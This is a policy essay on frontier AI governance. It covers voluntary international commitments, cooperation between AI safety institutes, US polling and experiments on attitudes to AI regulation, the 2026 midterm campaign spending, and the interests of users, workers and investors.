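International commitments on frontier AI are still mostly voluntary. The Bletchley summit produced a joint declaration in 2023, and companies made safety promises in Seoul in 2024. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit. On 9 November 2026 six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in building frontier models, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

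Testers have cooperated more closely than their governments have. The British and American bodies jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. They were still working together on Kimi K3 in July 2026, although the American centre had by then lost much of its freedom to publish. The British institute's chief technology officer visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the next year. A country that starts late can borrow methods and software through such cooperation, which weakens the argument that every government needs its own long experience with earlier AI.

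National scorecards give a broader but less reliable picture. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most did fairly well on having laws and institutions in place, but worse on technical evaluation and checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used only public information, and its contributors included AI companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against treating the results as a ranking.

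That warning is sensible, because public documents can make a weak system look strong. An assessor could credit the United States with a testing centre, a framework for reviewing models and a presidential task force, without knowing that the centre's findings barely affected the biggest decision of the year. The same assessor might mark Britain down because its institute has no legal powers. It would be fairer to give each country's testers the same unreleased model with planted flaws, then record what they found, how long they took and whether anyone with the power to act did so.

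## Public opinion, political attention and industry influence

The American testing rules of 2023 lasted only until a new president took office. Rules survive longer when voters would punish a politician for dropping them, and supporters of early deployment hope that living with AI creates such voters. Critics expect early deployment to draw attention to harms people can already see, such as lost jobs, and away from dangers that have not arrived. Most Americans now want more regulation of AI, but there is little evidence that using AI is the reason. In the most direct experiment on the question, using AI made people less supportive of limits on it.

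### What Americans want

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, each of a random sample of US adults. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong.

| Survey (2026) | Adults asked | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm | 34% expect more good |
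| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Nearly 40% see more harm than good | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | 39% expect a negative effect on the US | 18% expect a positive one |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society | 2% "extremely good" |

The results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Far fewer people gave a positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option that 37% of Pew's respondents chose. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

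People can dislike AI without wanting rules for it, so the Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In spring, 65% said too little and 8% said too much (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). Majorities of both parties said too little. So did 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, which suggests that many enthusiasts want regulation too.

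In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll was conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

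People can easily tell a pollster that human control is important, so a question that forces a tradeoff is a better test of their support. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that, when made to choose, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, the polling firm found much the same among 2,299 registered voters when the tradeoff was with American companies' competitiveness.

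The public has much less trust in the people who would write the rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Democrats may simply be judging the current administration. Still, a new regulator would start with wide public support for its task but little confidence that it could succeed.

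### The jump in 2023

Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023 but has not risen since, even though use has grown enormously. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share more concerned than excited was 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew did the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, when most people had yet to try it. The plateau since 2023 suggests that living with AI does not steadily create demand for governing it.

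Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, describes a similar pattern, with a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, and little movement afterwards. The shift could have come from people trying ChatGPT or from what they heard about AI. In spring 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned publicly about the technology. People could follow that news without using a chatbot, and a survey trend can't separate the two causes.

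Other poll questions show a different trend. In Gallup's polling, Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years while use was growing, then worsened in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, and to almost half among adults under 30, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. In 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup survey, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Ipsos likewise found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness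 in Europe and North America.

In Annenberg's summer survey of the United States, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Comparisons between rich and poorer countries do not show that heavy use makes people afraid, because these countries also differ in many other ways, including trust. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Southeast Asian countries were both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

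### What using AI does to support for regulation

Annenberg's summer figures also show how views on regulation vary with use.

| Use of AI in the past month | Government has done too little | Government has done too much | Oppose a data centre in their area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 13% | 64% |
| Light (once to a few times) | 70% | 8% | 60% |
| Heavy (many times or almost daily) | 63% | 6% | 60% |

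Heavy users were slightly less likely to want more regulation. Chance alone could produce a gap of seven or eight points in samples of this size, though the spring survey had a similar gap of ten points between light and heavy users. The small number of opponents is more striking. Among heavy users, ten times as many people thought the government had done too little as thought it had done too much.

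These are correlations, and people who already like AI probably use it more. The same problem affects *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which found that heavier users were more opposed to discouraging or banning AI that could have experiences of its own.

Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in spring and again in summer. Over those four months, opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The share who wanted more regulation rose by about three points, which could be chance. Greater use of AI can't explain the rise in opposition, because the share who reported using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. News and campaigning about data centres are likelier causes. Deployment can create opponents even among people who never use a chatbot, because they may still live near a data centre or pay the local electricity rate.

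An experiment can go further, because the researchers decide who uses AI. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to, then asked everyone about AI and politics.

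People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were no more worried about their own jobs, but they were more in favour of the government providing training for anyone who wants it, and they placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found the tool useful expected to benefit but thought about others who might lose out. On this evidence, contact with AI can increase demand for help with its effects while reducing demand for limits, and of the two, only limits would do much to govern stronger AI.

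The result comes from a single session of about half an hour, with questions straight afterwards. People who are impressed in that time may feel differently after three years of working with AI, especially if their employer has since cut their department. Haslberger has said that fears about personal job losses may grow as companies use AI more widely, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* Nobody seems to have run a longer experiment in which some people get AI for a year and others don't.

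Information about AI may affect public opinion more than experience with it does. Yotam Margalit and a colleague ran a field experiment in 2023 with about 1,500 American online workers. An algorithm or a human manager assigned each worker a task, which involved reading experts' comments about AI or, for comparison, about fashion. Being managed by an algorithm made people work less carefully but did not change their views on using algorithms for decisions such as parole. Reading about AI did change those views, several days later. Learning about risks such as racial bias lowered support, as King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* reports.

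In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. Public demand for rules therefore depends partly on who supplies information about AI, and AI companies can pay for a great deal of it. They also build the chatbots that were so persuasive in the experiments described earlier.

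### Present harms and catastrophic risks

A legislator who knows that the public wants more regulation still doesn't know what to regulate. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is remarkably high for a risk that few people discussed five years earlier. But the question mentioned the danger, so the poll can't show how many people would have thought of it unprompted, or whether they would rank it above concerns such as their electricity bill.

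Surveys can also direct attention through the topics they cover. Across its two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have in 13 areas, including jobs, privacy, children's safety and household utility costs, but not about large-scale attacks or loss of control over AI. A politician who read only those results would learn that 69% of Americans expect harm to privacy, but not how they view catastrophic risks.

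Most research on whether concern about one AI risk displaces concern about another has tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, not the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Whichever headlines they read, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe raised their concern about it without lowering their concern about present harms.

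This makes it less likely that more worry about one kind of AI risk means less worry about the other. But the survey showed people only a few headlines, so it doesn't settle whether years of news about chatbots and layoffs make people think less about a danger nobody has seen.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals, because a committee has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed evidence on policy and found that attention to current harms had not fallen as talk of existential risk grew, and had sometimes risen.

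The share of attention a topic receives can fall even as the total amount rises. Suppose a legislature holds four hearings on AI in one year, two of them about catastrophic risk. Three years later it holds 20, five of them about catastrophic risk. The topic's share of AI hearings has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the number of hearings on it has more than doubled.

In 2025, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Very few of that year's laws dealt mainly with catastrophic risk from frontier models, but California passed one, SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it about two weeks before signing SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, including those used by children. New York's governor signed a frontier safety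 law that December. Concern about children did not keep either state from acting on larger risks, and it may have helped by getting legislators used to regulating AI companies.

The 2026 congressional campaign focused much more on the effects of AI already in use. Candidates of both parties ran on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Rules on these subjects could build some capacity to govern stronger AI, since an agency that inspects chatbots for children needs testers and legal access to company records. But a law that lowers electricity bills near data centres would teach officials very little about controlling a dangerous model.

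### A resignation in September

The largest recent surge of public attention to catastrophic AI risk began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported the surge in its newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

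Polls from the following weeks suggest the public was paying attention. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that loss of control, once the subject of science fiction, was becoming a more pressing concern, and that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

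It is uncertain how much of this came from the resignation. Early that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which had a Critical rating for cybersecurity, and an election campaign was under way. A daily survey with the same questions before and after the resignation would help separate these causes.

Deployment alone doesn't explain the surge, because Coxon's warning came from knowledge of how a developer works, which customers don't have. A country that restricted AI sales but allowed research would still have had such insiders. But wide use may have given the warning a larger audience and helped the public take it seriously, since people had heard of Anthropic and could imagine its products getting stronger.

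If public attention to stronger AI depends on resignations and leaks, it will come in bursts, and governments will need to have proposals ready when it does. Protecting employees who speak out could inform the public more than releasing another chatbot would.

### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors entered the campaign early. In August 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would start with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both were initial sums, and Leading the Future's was at least five times as large.

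Anthropic's donation makes it hard to separate industry from safety groups, because a company that depends on selling AI was paying to elect people who would regulate it. It may have done so out of conviction, or because it expected rules to cost its rivals more. Either way, not every commercially successful developer opposes restraint.

The industry's political spending probably achieved less than its backers hoped. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, although AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

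A political group's win-loss record is weak evidence of what its campaign money did, because a group can win often by backing candidates in safe seats or from a party that wins heavily that year. If a group supports ten candidates who each already had a 90% chance of winning, it can expect nine victories even if its spending changed no votes. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing close races that were similar except for the spending.

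Money can also influence policy before a vote, by discouraging a bill or softening an order, as lobbying apparently did with the time limit in President Trump's June order. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, even though much of the industry wanted such a ban. Lobbying seems to work better on details that few voters notice than on questions simple enough for a headline.

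According to Transformer, the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, but any such law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Those hearings would be a better test of political attention than the campaign was, because they would show whether legislators focus on frontier models or only on the issues that won them votes.

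### Users, workers and investors

Early deployment could also create groups with a reason to fight restrictions. The clearest example among users came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

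In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people, enough to fill a politician's inbox. But they were protesting against a company's product decision, and OpenAI eventually withdrew the model. It would be more useful to ask the customers who lost Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 whether they think the government should have the power to cut off access. People who lost a tool they needed for work might answer very differently from heavy users in a general survey.

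Workers currently seem unlikely to oppose restraints on AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some hours to AI. Across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time in the past year. People can rely on AI every day and still fear it, and Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness often went together. Workers might object to losing AI as more jobs come to depend on it, but the surveys show no sign of this yet.

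Investors have a more direct reason to resist. On 5 November, two days after the election, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. The election can't have caused the whole decline, because shares in chip companies had already fallen by more than 10% in October.

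Investors treated political restraint as a financial risk, and many voters hold shares through their pensions. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracked the Nasdaq would have lost about $12,000 between the October peak and 5 November. If voters blamed regulation for such losses, the support for stricter rules in today's surveys could weaken just as a government tried to act on it. But a long fall could also help regulators by leaving AI companies with less money for campaigns and for building the next model.
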